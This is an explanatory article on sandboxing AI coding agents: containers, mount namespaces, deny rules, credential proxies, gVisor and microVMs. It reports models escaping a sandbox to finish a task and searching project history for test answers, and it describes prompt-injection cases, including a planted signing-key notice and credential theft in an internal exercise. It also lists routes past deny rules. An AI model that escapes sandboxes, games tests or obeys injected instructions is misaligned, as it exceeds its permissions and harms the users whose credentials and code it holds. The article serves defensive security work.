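# Container and hardware-level isolation for AI coding agents that handle sensitive workloads

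## Coding agents, sensitive workloads and the layers of isolation

An AI coding agent is a language model joined to a program that can act on a computer. Given a programming task, it reads source code, edits files, installs packages and runs commands until the work is finished. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are widely used examples. These agents often run on machines that also hold passwords, private data or a company's own code, so engineers use barriers, known as isolation, to restrict what an agent can access and limit the damage if it does something it should not. These barriers range from a few limits on what one program may open to a separate virtual computer with its own operating system.

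### One task through the loop

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) starts with an ordinary request from a developer, who asks a coding agent to fix the failing tests in a program's login code. The request goes first to the harness, the program that prompts the language model and carries out its tool calls. The harness adds standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note of the current folder, then sends all of this to the model, which usually runs on the provider's servers.

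The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Here it would probably request a run of the test suite. The harness runs the tests, appends their output to the text and queries the model again. The next replies might request a source file, then an edit, then another test run. One request from the developer can lead to hundreds of these rounds. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

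The model only produces text. In describing its own tools, OpenAI notes that a model alone can propose a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), but something else has to run it. The harness does this, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines it as "the non-learned code around the LLM". Every effect on a file or a network connection therefore comes from an ordinary process, which the operating system treats like any other process the developer started.

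Coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user, according to *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI red team. A command that tests the login code can therefore open every file the developer can open, including files unrelated to logins. Bouras and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning that naming a resource is enough to act on it. An unrestricted shell command gives an agent the broadest power, because it can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's history or install software.

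Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compare the agent's position to ring 0, the processor mode reserved for the core of the operating system. They argue that inside the agent, the user's request, web pages and file contents all reach the same model, and its output runs with the user's full authority, with no lower privilege level for untrusted text. Taken literally, the comparison overstates the agent's power, since a developer's account normally has far less than ring 0.

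Products do place checks on this authority. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves sensitive actions one at a time, though Anthropic's security documentation warns that an approved shell command can still write anywhere the user's account can. Interactive sessions now start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Both checks have gaps. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them, and that the reviewing model lets through about 17% of overeager actions. The 93% approval rate means that the prompt seldom changes what the agent does, though it doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are presumably harmless.

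### Three sensitive workloads

Many coding tasks need little protection. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) describes a setup that gives the agent full administrative rights inside a virtual machine and accepts that anything in the project may leak. Nagashima recommends this setup for research where secrecy of the code is not a primary requirement. It would be reckless for a sensitive workload, meaning a task whose data, code or credentials would cause serious harm if someone read, altered or sent them out.

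The most common sensitive workload is a code repository on a developer's machine that also holds cloud credentials. According to NVIDIA, such machines commonly contain access keys in environment variables, cloud credentials in the home directory, tokens in settings files and keys to remote servers. An agent fixing a login test needs none of these but can still reach them.

A hospital data pipeline poses a harder problem. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company whose subsidiaries serve major hospital networks. An audit found 12 access keys in one agent's shell startup file and, on another machine, a credentials file that every process could read. The keys can be moved elsewhere, but an agent that processes patient records has to be able to read them. In the United States, an unauthorized disclosure also triggers a legal duty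 to give notice within 60 days.

In the third example, a company runs agents for many customers at once. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one physical machine serves many customers and each agent gets its own small virtual machine. The operator did not write the code that runs there and cannot vet everyone who sends it. The customers don't know one another, and some may be hostile. An agent that does exactly what its own user intended can still seriously harm another customer. Anthropic says that with the code-execution feature of its chat product, it is protecting its own infrastructure, and each customer from the others, rather than anyone's laptop.

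### Sources of harm and prompt injection

Anthropic sorts the risks by source. User misuse includes both malice and carelessness, such as running a destructive command without understanding it. Model misbehavior means a harmful action that nobody requested. The company has seen its models escape a sandbox to complete a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It adds that better models do not simply reduce this risk, because they misread situations less often but find more unexpected routes to a goal. External attackers work through the tools, files and network connections that the agent uses.

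Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models in which an attacker inserts text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from someone entitled to give one. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in material that the agent will read. Bouras and colleagues list five places for it in a coding project: the documentation, the instruction file that the harness loads automatically, reusable prompt templates, source code comments and command output.

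Their login example shows that such an attack can be hard to recognize. A planted test file prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, with a new value. If the agent makes the edit and the developer commits it, the attacker can forge logins. The agent has read no secret and contacted no suspicious site. A container would not have stopped this either, because editing source files is the agent's job. Isolation limits where an agent can act but does not ensure that the work it does there is sound.

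Prompt injection can also arrive through the user. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to read the machine's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defenses failed because they rely on the user's intent, and the instruction came from the user. Limits on file access or outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft regardless of who entered the prompt.

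Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that better training could make isolation obsolete. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, it explains that current defenses try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently make one. The NCSC prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that an outsider tricks into acting on their behalf.

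Measured attack success rates vary widely. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 real attacks, found hidden in text on GitHub, against five models. Four never complied, and the fifth, a small, fast model, complied in about one case in five. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, some of them old, reports an average success rate of 19.6%, as scored by a judging model. On another benchmark, Anthropic reports a success rate of about 0.1% for a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7, rising to 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses. These results are compatible, because attacks found in the wild tend to be cruder than those a determined opponent would devise, and the GitHub replay allowed each model only one response, with simulated tools. Better models resist far more often, but an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, and a small,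 cheap model is the natural choice for an agent that processes every new message on a public project.

### Two directions of protection

A barrier around an agent has two jobs, and it can do one well while failing at the other. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) calls them the south and north boundaries. The south boundary protects the host, the machine running the sandbox, by preventing the agent from installing malware there or deleting the owner's files. The north boundary lies between the sandbox and the outside network. It keeps the data inside from leaving and protects other people's systems from an agent that has turned hostile. A large part of the appeal of isolation is that both boundaries work regardless of why the agent turned hostile, so they protect against a careless user, an errant model and an attacker alike.

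On the developer's laptop, the south boundary matters most because the cloud keys are on the host. At the hospital, the patient records are already inside the sandbox, and the danger is that they leave. The company with many customers must guard against both risks, and its south boundary must also protect each customer from the other customers.

File system and network isolation also depend on each other. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's sandbox, an agent with free network access could send out any sensitive file it can read, while an agent with free access to the file system could tamper with the machine until it gained network access. Strong protection against one risk does not guarantee protection against another. Nagashima considers the most drastic barrier available, a separate physical computer for the agent. This removes any path from a guest system to its host,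 but it does not restrict network traffic or protect credentials that the user has supplied.

Two more tools therefore belong to the north boundary. Egress control limits which network destinations and services an isolated agent can reach. A credential proxy runs outside the sandbox and adds the real credential to approved requests, so the agent can use an account without holding its key.

### The ladder of isolation layers

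Isolation layers differ mainly in how they use the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls files, memory, processes and devices. To open a file or start another program, a program sends the kernel a request, known as a system call. Code that exploits a kernel flaw through these calls may take over the whole machine, so it matters a good deal which kernel handles them.

| Layer | What it is | Kernel that answers the agent's code |
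|---|---|---|
| OS-level sandbox | Kernel-enforced limits on a process's file and network access, without a separate system image. Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux are examples. | The host's |
| Container | A group of processes with its own restricted view of the system, including which files it can name at all. Docker and Podman create them. | The host's |
| User-space kernel | A program such as gVisor that answers most system calls itself, so that fewer reach the host kernel. | Mostly the substitute |
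| MicroVM | A stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel and few emulated devices. A hypervisor, software that uses the processor's virtualization features, keeps it apart from the host. | Its own |
| Confidential VM | A virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, so that the host's operator cannot read it. | Its own |

Hardware-level isolation includes microVMs, full virtual machines, confidential VMs and separate physical machines. NVIDIA prefers full virtualization to gVisor, and gVisor to anything that shares the host's kernel. It argues that coding agents run arbitrary code by design and can therefore target kernel flaws directly. Prasakis agrees that containers are weaker than microVMs, but argues that how a microVM compares with a policy-based sandbox such as Seatbelt depends on the type of attack.

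The confidential VM fits awkwardly among the layers of isolation because its distinctive feature is protecting the guest from the host, the reverse of what the other layers are for. That protection can still be useful. *Airlock* (2026) describes a design that uses hardware-backed isolation to preserve policy checks and activity logs even after an agent has taken over both its sandbox and the underlying operating system.

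The name of a layer also doesn't show how much of the agent it encloses. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the bundled shell tool, and that tools from other suppliers must guard themselves. According to the University of Vermont's help page *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, the most common mistake is to assume that the built-in sandbox restricts everything. The microVMs that Wu and colleagues describe enclose the harness, the workspace and every tool process together. A layer's name can also understate the isolation, since desktop container products may already run their containers inside a virtual machine, as Nagashima observes.

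### Three claims and the evidence for them

Advice about isolating coding agents rests on three claims. One is that a production agent should at least run in a container that contains no sensitive resources. This suits the laptop case well, but it doesn't fully work in the hospital case, where the agent needs sensitive data to do its task.

Another claim is that some workloads need a boundary enforced by the processor's virtualization hardware. Wu and colleagues assume this for machines that serve many customers, but it is much less obvious whether it holds for a single developer or a hospital.

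Stronger isolation costs more money and limits what the agent can do. Each virtual machine occupies memory for as long as its task runs, and someone has to maintain it. A tightly closed environment also gives the agent less to work with. Anthropic says of its chat product's container that the possible damage is minimal, "but so is the ceiling on what Claude can do".

No single kind of evidence settles these claims. Analyzing a design can establish which routes a boundary closes in principle, but not whether it was built correctly. Public records of security flaws help assess the implementation, but the number of known flaws depends partly on how hard people have looked. Controlled tests show what particular agents do under particular conditions, but the results become outdated quickly because the models change. An incident proves that a failure can happen in real use, but not how often, because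 nobody publishes how much use passes without incident.

Measurements of speed and memory use are the most exact evidence available, but they are specific to the machine and task tested. Surveys and usage data add evidence from people who work with the isolation, though survey respondents may not be representative. The systems that companies deploy also provide some evidence, because those companies bear the losses when a boundary fails, but a company may choose a layer for its price or convenience as readily as for its strength.

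## Why leaving a secret out of the container is stronger than forbidding access to it

The developer with the failing login tests keeps cloud credentials in a home directory, and the agent fixing those tests doesn't need them. The developer could leave the credentials in place and forbid the agent to read them, through written instructions, approval prompts, or deny rules that refuse listed commands or paths. Running the agent in a container that lacks the credentials file is stronger, because a prohibition has to cover every way of reaching the file, while no program inside the container can open a file that has no path there.

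### How a container hides a file

Linux builds its directory tree by mounting, which means attaching a disk or a directory from elsewhere at a chosen point in the tree. A mount namespace gives a group of processes its own list of mounts and therefore its own directory tree. According to the Linux manual's *mount_namespaces(7)*, a new namespace starts with a copy of its parent's list, so creating one does not by itself hide the credentials.

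The hiding comes from what the container software does next:

1. It prepares a directory that holds the container's own system files.
2. It attaches the host folders that the user has chosen to share, such as the project, inside that directory.
3. It makes the prepared directory the new root, the top of the namespace's directory tree, with a system call described in the Linux manual's *pivot_root(2)*. The old root moves to a temporary folder inside the new one.
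4. It detaches the old root and deletes the temporary folder.

An early specification for runc, the program that starts Docker's containers, gives the last two steps in the same order (a copy is in Debian's source archive). Detaching the old root is essential. Docker once used an older call, chroot, which changed the process's root directory but kept the host's mounts in the namespace. Larsson explained in *libcontainer*, the Docker component that was changed, that a process that broke out of chroot could reach the host's files. After the change, the host filesystem was "fully invisible to the namespace".

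Suppose a test script inside the container tries to open the credentials file by its full path. According to the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel starts at the root directory of the process that made the request. It looks up the first folder name there, then the next name inside that folder, and so on to the end of the path. If a folder along the way is missing, the kernel returns "No such file or directory". If a folder exists but the process lacks permission to search it, the kernel returns "Permission denied".

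The obvious ways to reach a secret left out of the container fail. Going up from the container's root directory leads back to the same directory. A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another path, only makes the kernel do the same kind of lookup again. Administrator rights inside the container override permission checks, but they don't help when the lookup finds nothing. Scripts, compilers and version-control programs all get the same result because they depend on the same kernel. *Towards Least Privilege Containers with CIMPLIFIER* (Rastogi, Davidson and colleagues, 2016) describes container isolation generally as based on this principle, that a resource with no name in a namespace can't be reached from inside it. A program can't address a process outside its namespace either, because that process has no number there.

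This protection depends on setting up the container correctly. The container software must not pass in an open folder from the host, because a process can reach files through paths relative to its current folder or any folder it holds open. A container with the privilege to mount the host's disk could make the missing file reachable again. Most modern Linux systems also share mount events between namespaces by default, so a disk that the host later attaches under a shared folder can appear inside the container unless the container software turns this sharing off. Since the container uses the host's kernel, a serious kernel flaw could also defeat the protection.

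A mount can also hide a single file in a folder that has to stay visible. In an example from the Linux manual, an administrator hides the system's password file by mounting an empty device over it. The kernel locks this mount, so a process in a less privileged namespace cannot remove it. A developer could hide a project's settings file the same way, but this would not hide other copies of its contents.

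### Instructions, prompts and deny rules

Written instructions are the weakest way to forbid access. Claude Code delivers its project instruction file to the model as an ordinary message, and Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, notes that nothing guarantees that the model will follow it. Approval prompts let a person refuse a request, but they don't cover every read. In manual mode, Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking, including one that prints a file.

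The harness checks each tool call against its deny rules before running it, and the University of Vermont notes that users cannot override a deny rule set by their organization. But the check covers the request, not what a program does once it starts, and an agent fixing a failing test runs scripts repeatedly. A rule against reading the credentials file stops Claude Code's own file tools and common commands that name the file. Soldani explains that without the OS-level sandbox, the rule does not stop a script that opens the file itself.

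Turning on the harness's sandbox closes that gap, because the kernel then applies the restriction to shell commands and everything they start. Other gaps remain, because Claude Code's built-in file tools, local tool servers and hooks (scripts that the harness runs automatically at set points) all run outside the sandbox. Anthropic says the shell sandbox is not enough on its own for unattended work and suggests running it inside a container or virtual machine.

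Users also have to know the exceptions to these rules. Soldani found that on a personal, unmanaged installation, one kind of add-on can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block. Accounts of the sandbox's read rules differ. In August 2026 the University of Vermont wrote that a rule allowing a read takes precedence over one denying it, so users can widen access. Soldani, checking a November release, reports that the rule with the more specific path takes precedence. The two accounts may describe the same behavior, but anyone relying on a rule to protect a credential would need to find out which rule applies.

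In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named the principle of complete mediation, which requires every access to every object to pass a check. A mount namespace comes close to this for files because the kernel looks up every path that any program inside it requests. Permission rules and a sandbox could also achieve it together if every access were checked by at least one of them.

### Fifteen routes to one file

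*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes using Claude Code on a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of the program's files contain unpublished or licensed models of materials and chemical reactions. The agent must not read these files, because whatever it reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine. But the compiler must read them to build the simulation, and it runs in the same container and under the same user account as the agent.

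Roy listed fifteen ways the contents of a protected file could reach the model, then classified each against the container, the permission rules, the sandbox and the instruction file.

| What covers the route | Routes | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 | An ordinary command names the protected file |
| Sandbox alone | 7 | The command's text does not match the rule, but the kernel still sees the path |
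| Permission rules alone | 1 | The agent uses its built-in file reader, which runs outside the sandbox |
| Neither | 5 | A program that the rules already permit does the reading |

The five routes that neither covers go through a build recipe, a tool server, a hook, the version-control history and the compiler. The instruction file prohibits access through all fifteen routes but does not enforce the prohibition.

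Roy classified most of the 60 combinations of 15 routes and four mechanisms by reasoning rather than testing. Roy read four directly from the rule set, took five from the vendor's documentation, and inferred 21 from those sources or from how the command shell works. The other 30 follow from the setup, because every protected file was in a folder accessible from the container and an instruction file never enforces anything. Roy tried only two of the routes, both on decoy files, and the harness blocked both. Nobody else checked the classification.

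More tests would help, because two accounts of symbolic links seem to conflict. Roy infers that a read through a symbolic link gets past the permission rules, while Soldani reports that Claude Code follows such links before comparing a path with its rules. Both could be right, since each of Roy's rules pairs one command with one target, and rules written differently might cover more routes. The five uncovered routes show that even a carefully maintained setup can have gaps, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

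The maintenance itself is informative. Roy kept one deny list for five weeks, always protecting the same two locations, and revised it four times.

| Version | Rules | Distinct commands | New commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 10 | n/a |
| First revision | 488 | 128 | 118 |
| Second revision | 540 | 141 | 13 |
| Third revision | 556 | 145 | 4 |
| Fourth revision | 586 | 145 | 0 |

The last revision suggests that the list was not nearly complete, even though the number of new commands was falling. It added 30 rules because fifteen commands already on the list were blocked for a protected directory but not for a protected single file, and no rule could require equal protection for both. Roy now generates the rules from one inventory, which fixes that mistake. Adding more rules would not close the five remaining routes, because they use programs that the agent needs. A list of mounts,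 by contrast, may have only a few entries, and anything missing from it stays out of reach by default.

The rules also got in the way of ordinary work. In seven weeks the harness refused 64 commands, and 54 of those refusals blocked a whole chain because of one part. A typical chain deleted an old build, configured a new one and compiled it. The deletion matched a rule, so the harness refused all three steps. Roy classified only four of the 64 refusals as involving a protected file, though this may be an undercount because the sorting method assigned that category last. Another 28 kept the agent within set boundaries, 26 concerned destructive commands, five were deliberate tests and one fitted no category. Roy did not count the commands that went through, so the refusal rate is unknown.

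### Files the task cannot do without

The container blocked none of the fifteen routes. Its mount namespace worked as designed, but Roy had mounted the whole project, including the protected files, because the compiler needed them. The main limit of omission is that it protects only what the task can do without. It can protect the cloud credentials on the laptop, but not a licensed reaction model that the build needs or the patient records that a hospital's agent has to process.

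It can also be hard to know in advance what a task needs. Rastogi and colleagues built a tool that records which files a containerized application uses during trial runs, then packs only those into smaller containers. The resulting images were 58–95% smaller, which suggests how much of an ordinary container its application never uses. If the trial runs miss a feature, the tool may leave out files that the feature needs. That risk is manageable for a web server, which does much the same thing every day, but a coding agent's next task may require a tool that no earlier task used. Removing known secrets is therefore more practical than predicting every legitimate need.

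When a protected file has to stay in the container, the agent may be able to read it through a program that is allowed to open it. Norm Hardy introduced the term "confused deputy" in 1988, and the NCSC applies it to the language model. In Roy's setup, the deputy is instead the compiler, and the untrusted agent uses the compiler's authority. The compiler has permission to open the protected files and can print their contents, and the agent can run it and read its output. If a secret is absent from the container, no program inside can give the agent access to it.

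An administrator could try to write the distinction into the kernel. SELinux, a security system built into Linux, assigns programs to domains and files to types, so a policy can let the compiler read a file that the agent cannot. Roy had no such control over the host machine, and kernel rules of this kind would still leave the compiler's output open. Roy sets out what a complete solution would need:

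- The check has to happen when a program opens the file, because a command's text doesn't reliably show which files it will open.
- Permission to read must not pass to other programs that the reader starts.
- The agent must not be able to gain that permission simply by starting the permitted program.
- Something has to limit what the permitted program hands back.

Roy found no system with the third property. ActPlane, a research system from 2026, comes closest, but it passes the agent's restrictions on to every program the agent starts. The compiler therefore cannot read the protected file either, and the build fails. Adding an exception for the compiler fixes the build, but the agent can then use that exception.

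A trusted broker is a partial solution that needs no kernel changes. A second user account holds the protected files outside the agent's filesystem and runs the build. The agent can submit only a revision of its own code, cannot edit the build recipe, and receives a filtered reply. In effect, the files are again left out of the agent's environment, but the agent keeps one narrow channel to an outside account that can read them.

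Leaving the protected code out of the container takes away the loop of editing, building and reading errors that makes a coding agent useful. A broker that returns only "pass" or "fail" doesn't show the agent what went wrong, while one that returns the full error message may reveal the line of protected code that caused it. The finished program also reveals some information, because it contains the numerical constants of the models it implements. Somebody also has to maintain the build recipe by hand, because the agent is no longer allowed to. Roy recommends a broker when the protected files are stable and separate from the code the agent edits. When those files are themselves under development, a broker removes most of the reason for having the agent. Roy continues to use the original setup, accepts that error messages reveal some protected code, and has not closed the compiler route.

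### What else has to be absent

Leaving the home directory out of the container excludes the most obvious secrets, but several others get in other ways, and some of them don't involve files.

**Environment variables** are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts, and developers often keep access keys in them. Mounts have no effect on them. According to Soldani, the commands that Claude Code runs inherit any secret in its own environment, with or without the sandbox, unless the user adds a specific control. One such control removes variables that look like credentials by name or value, so it can miss a secret with an unremarkable name. Starting the container without secrets in its environment is more reliable.

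Many projects keep passwords in a settings file that developers deliberately leave out of version control, but that file is still in the project folder. In one mode of its agent sandboxes, Docker mounts the developer's project read-only and gives the agent a private copy to edit. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that the agent can still read everything in the original folder, including the files that version control ignores. If the project already contains a hard link to a file stored elsewhere, an agent with the usual writable mount can read and change that file too.

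Deleting a password from the current code leaves it in the version history, which is one of the five routes that neither of Roy's mechanisms covered. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source tool that runs each agent job in its own microVM. The tool never copies the version-control folder into the workspace, and it leaves out files whose names suggest credentials. Without the history, the agent can't look up when and why somebody changed a line, which can matter when it is tracking down a bug.

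A socket is an endpoint through which a program talks to a service. Docker's control socket lets a program start containers on the host, and Docker warns that mounting it into the coding agent's container gives that agent full access to the developer's environment. Forwarding an SSH agent, a service that uses the developer's private keys to log in to other machines, is a milder risk. The keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can use the service to authenticate or sign something. Docker's sandboxes forward the SSH agent by default.

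A cloud server can usually obtain temporary credentials from a metadata service at an internal network address. This works without any credential file in the container, so the operator has to block the address. Ghosh's tool refuses connections to known metadata addresses even if the operator's list of approved destinations includes them.

An agent can also affect the host later if the container can write to the developer's real project folder. It can change build scripts, editor settings and the scripts that version control runs on every commit, and the developer may later run these outside the container, where the credentials are available. Docker recommends reviewing such changes before use, as if they came from an untrusted contributor. Giving the agent a private copy of the project inside the sandbox helps, because no changes reach the host until the developer fetches them, but someone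 still has to review them.

The harness's location matters for the same reason. If only the shell commands run in the container and the harness stays on the host, its built-in file tools still use the host's directory tree. Docker notes that some local tool servers in its own product similarly run on the host, outside the agent's virtual machine.

### The laptop example, resource by resource

The following table applies these mechanisms to the laptop. Its entries are deduced from documented behavior and Roy's analysis, and have not been tested. The middle column assumes that deny rules name the sensitive files and that the harness's sandbox is off. The last column assumes that the whole agent runs in a container that holds the repository and the usual programming tools.

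| Resource | Bare laptop | Deny rules | Container with only the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credentials in the home directory | Readable | Blocked for the file tools and for common commands that name the file; a script can still read them | No such file |
| Private key for remote servers | Readable | Same as above | No such file, but usable if the developer forwards an SSH agent |
| Access key in an environment variable | Available to every command | Still available to every command | Absent unless the developer passes it in |
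| Password file in the project, ignored by version control | Readable | Same as the cloud credentials | Readable if the container mounts the working folder; absent from a fresh clone |
| Old password in the version history | Readable | Readable through the version-control program | Readable unless the copy omits the history |
| Docker's control socket | Usable if the developer's account can use it | A script can still use it | Absent unless the developer mounts it |
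| Source code for the login system | Readable and writable | Readable and writable | Readable and writable |

Switching on the sandbox would improve the middle column because a script run as a shell command could no longer read the named files, although hooks and local tool servers still could. The last row is the same in every column because the agent needs the login code to do the task. Whether access to these secrets leads to harm depends partly on whether agents use the credentials they find.

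### Credential proxies

Sometimes the agent has to use a credential, for example to push its changes to GitHub, call a paid service or reach its own model provider. A credential proxy is designed for these cases.

In Ghosh's version, the developer ties each key to particular hosts and to one field of the request. The agent's virtual machine receives a random placeholder, which ordinary software treats as the key. The virtual machine has no network card, so every request goes through a proxy on the host. If the destination and the field both match, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request on. In traffic it can read, the proxy blocks the placeholder anywhere else and removes the real key from replies. To read encrypted traffic, the proxy needs the sandbox to trust a certificate authority that the proxy controls, which Ghosh restricts to the hosts tied to a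 key. The proxy cannot read other encrypted connections, but the most that could escape through them is a useless placeholder.

Ghosh, who developed the tool, reports that it passed all 13 end-to-end checks on real virtualization hardware. In one check, the proxy inserted a key for the correct host and blocked an attempt to send it in a different field. Automated tests with malformed input also found nine problems, which Ghosh fixed. These results are reasonable evidence that the mechanism works as described, but the tool is in its first version, and a developer's own checks tend to cover only the attacks the developer thought of.

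The proxy prevents theft of the key but not misuse of the account. Soldani calls hiding a credential behind a placeholder "a grant of use, not a redaction". An agent that follows a malicious instruction can still do whatever the proxy permits, and the service will receive a properly authenticated request. Ghosh states that the tool does not assess what an approved host receives, so data can leave through an approved destination. This is the confused deputy problem again, now outside the sandbox, because the proxy holds the authority and uses it on behalf of any program inside that sends an acceptable request.

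How much harm this allows depends on how closely the proxy examines each request. A proxy that checks only the destination lets the agent do anything the key allows there. Soldani notes that if a Claude Code user does not name specific hosts for a hidden credential, the real value can go to every approved domain. For the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic built a proxy for version-control traffic that also checks the branch and repository. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, it confirms that a push goes only to the configured branch before it attaches the real token. An agent behind that proxy could still push bad code to its own branch, but it could not use the token to overwrite another branch or project.

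Few services have a proxy that understands their requests in such detail, so the credential's own permissions still matter. Soldani recommends short-lived keys limited to the service, action and environment the task needs, with approval at the receiving system for anything consequential. For the login fix, a suitable token could submit changes to one repository for review and do nothing else. The worst an agent could do with it is submit bad changes, which a reviewer would have a chance to catch.

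## What hardware-level isolation adds to a container

Leaving the cloud credentials out of a container protects them only while the kernel enforces the container's view of the filesystem. The host and every container on the machine share that kernel, which stores their mounts, permissions and process IDs in its memory. An attacker who can run code inside the kernel can change all of these, so one exploitable flaw may undo every namespace at once. Hardware-level isolation gives the agent's code its own kernel and uses the processor to separate that kernel from the host.

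### The shared kernel

Abhishek Bhardwaj, who builds agent infrastructure at OpenAI, distinguishes two kinds of takeover in the talk *From fork() to Fleet* (2026). An attacker who becomes root, the administrator account, still runs code in ring 3, the processor's least privileged mode, and has to go through the kernel to access files and devices. If the attacker exploits the kernel itself, their code runs in ring 0 and can access them directly. Container software can remove many of root's usual powers, but it can't restrict code in ring 0.

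The usual defense is seccomp, a Linux feature that can remove a good deal of risk by blocking chosen system calls. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), which describes Amazon's microVM software, cites research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, so blocking the rarely used calls should help most. But seccomp must still allow the calls that the software needs. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu from 2015 needed 224.

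Filtering a coding agent's system calls is hard because nobody knows which calls its next package, debugger or browser will need. Bhardwaj notes that if the filter is too strict, a legitimate tool fails and the operator has to loosen the rules afterwards. According to the gVisor project, which develops a user-space kernel, a filter loose enough for most programs exposes most of the kernel. Any call the filter permits still goes to the host's kernel, which leaves the program "only one system call away from host compromise".

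### Opening a file in a container and in gVisor

Suppose the agent's test script opens the file containing the login code. In an ordinary container, the system call switches the processor to ring 0, where the host's kernel looks up the path in the container's mount namespace and checks permissions. The kernel then runs the code for the file's filesystem and returns a file descriptor, a number that the script uses for later reads. The host's kernel does all this work on input from the script.

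gVisor puts another program in between. Its main part, the Sentry, does the job of a kernel but runs as an ordinary process. Its developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents many common memory errors. The same request now takes a longer route:

1. gVisor intercepts the system call before the host's kernel can act on it. By default it uses seccomp for this, to redirect calls instead of filtering them.
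2. The Sentry looks up the path. If the path belongs to something gVisor itself simulates, such as the list of running processes, the Sentry answers without opening a host file.
3. For a project file, the Sentry asks the Gofer, a slightly more trusted process that manages the container's files.
4. The Gofer opens the file on the host and passes back a file descriptor, which the Sentry uses to read and write.

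The host's kernel still opens the file, but gVisor's code composes the request, so the script can't choose the request's exact arguments. gVisor's *Security Model* notes that the Sentry has an empty mount namespace and may make only a short list of host system calls. Operators can configure gVisor so that the Sentry opens files directly, which lengthens that list, or so that the Gofer also reads and writes them.

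An attacker who becomes root inside gVisor controls only simulated system settings. To reach the host's kernel, the attacker would normally need a flaw in the Sentry and then a flaw in the host's kernel that the Sentry's few permitted calls can trigger. The Sentry and the Linux kernel share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to appear in both. However, the agent can't use any Linux feature that gVisor's developers haven't rebuilt.

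### What the processor does

gVisor normally separates the two kernels in software. A virtual machine relies on the processor, which has a separate guest mode for this purpose. Intel calls the host's side VMX root mode and the guest's side VMX non-root mode, and each has its own ring 0 and ring 3. The guest's kernel can therefore run in ring 0, with full control over the programs inside the virtual machine, and still have no control over the host.

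Memory is divided in a similar way. Programs use virtual addresses, which a kernel's page tables translate into physical locations. In a virtual machine, that translation produces only a "guest physical" address. The processor looks this up in a second table to find the real location, a method that the Linux kernel documentation's *The x86 kvm shadow mmu* calls two-dimensional paging. The guest's kernel controls the first table and the hypervisor controls the second. The guest has no address for host memory that isn't in the second table. A mount namespace similarly protects a file by leaving it out, but here an attacker who takes over the guest's kernel still can't edit the second table.

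When an operation needs the host's help, such as reading from a virtual disk or using memory that the host hasn't yet supplied, the processor suspends the guest and switches to the hypervisor. This switch is called a VM exit. On Linux, KVM, part of the host's kernel, receives the exit. It passes many device requests to a virtual machine monitor, a host program that sets up the virtual machine and imitates its hardware.

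Apart from leaks through the hardware itself, an attacker inside the guest can target only the code that handles these exits and the data the guest shares with the host. How well a virtual machine isolates the guest depends largely on the amount and quality of that code.

### Opening the same file in a virtual machine

In a Firecracker microVM, the test script's request goes to the guest's kernel, which looks up the path and runs its own filesystem code. This may happen without a VM exit, as *NACRE* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes of system calls in virtual machines generally. If the guest already has the needed data in memory, the host does nothing. Otherwise, the guest's disk driver requests blocks by number, and Firecracker reads them from a disk-image file on the host.

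The host receives block numbers, not file names. The guest's filesystem code therefore processes any unusual path, link or directory that an attacker creates. Agache and colleagues chose this design over a shared folder because filesystems are large and complex, while the code for Firecracker's entire virtual disk is about 1,400 lines. Firecracker's other devices are a network card, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller.

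Firecracker also confines its own monitor. A program called the jailer gives the monitor a nearly empty directory tree and separate namespaces, then limits it to 24 system calls and 30 device-control requests. An attacker who breaks into the monitor through a virtual device must still escape a sandbox very like a container. But a flaw in KVM could bypass this second barrier, because KVM is part of the host's kernel.

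A full virtual machine handles the request in the same way up to the monitor, which is usually a much larger program. QEMU, the best-known monitor on Linux, supports more than 40 virtual devices, including USB, video and sound. In 2020 it could need up to 270 system calls and had over 1.4 million lines of code, compared with about 50,000 for Firecracker. Bhardwaj says that many past escapes attacked QEMU's device code, which is in C, a language that leaves memory safety to the programmer.

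According to Bhardwaj, the "micro" in microVM refers to the smaller virtual machine monitor, not to what runs inside. An agent can have a complete Linux system in either a microVM or a full virtual machine. Some tasks need a full virtual machine, such as testing software on Windows, because Firecracker could not start Windows without major changes.

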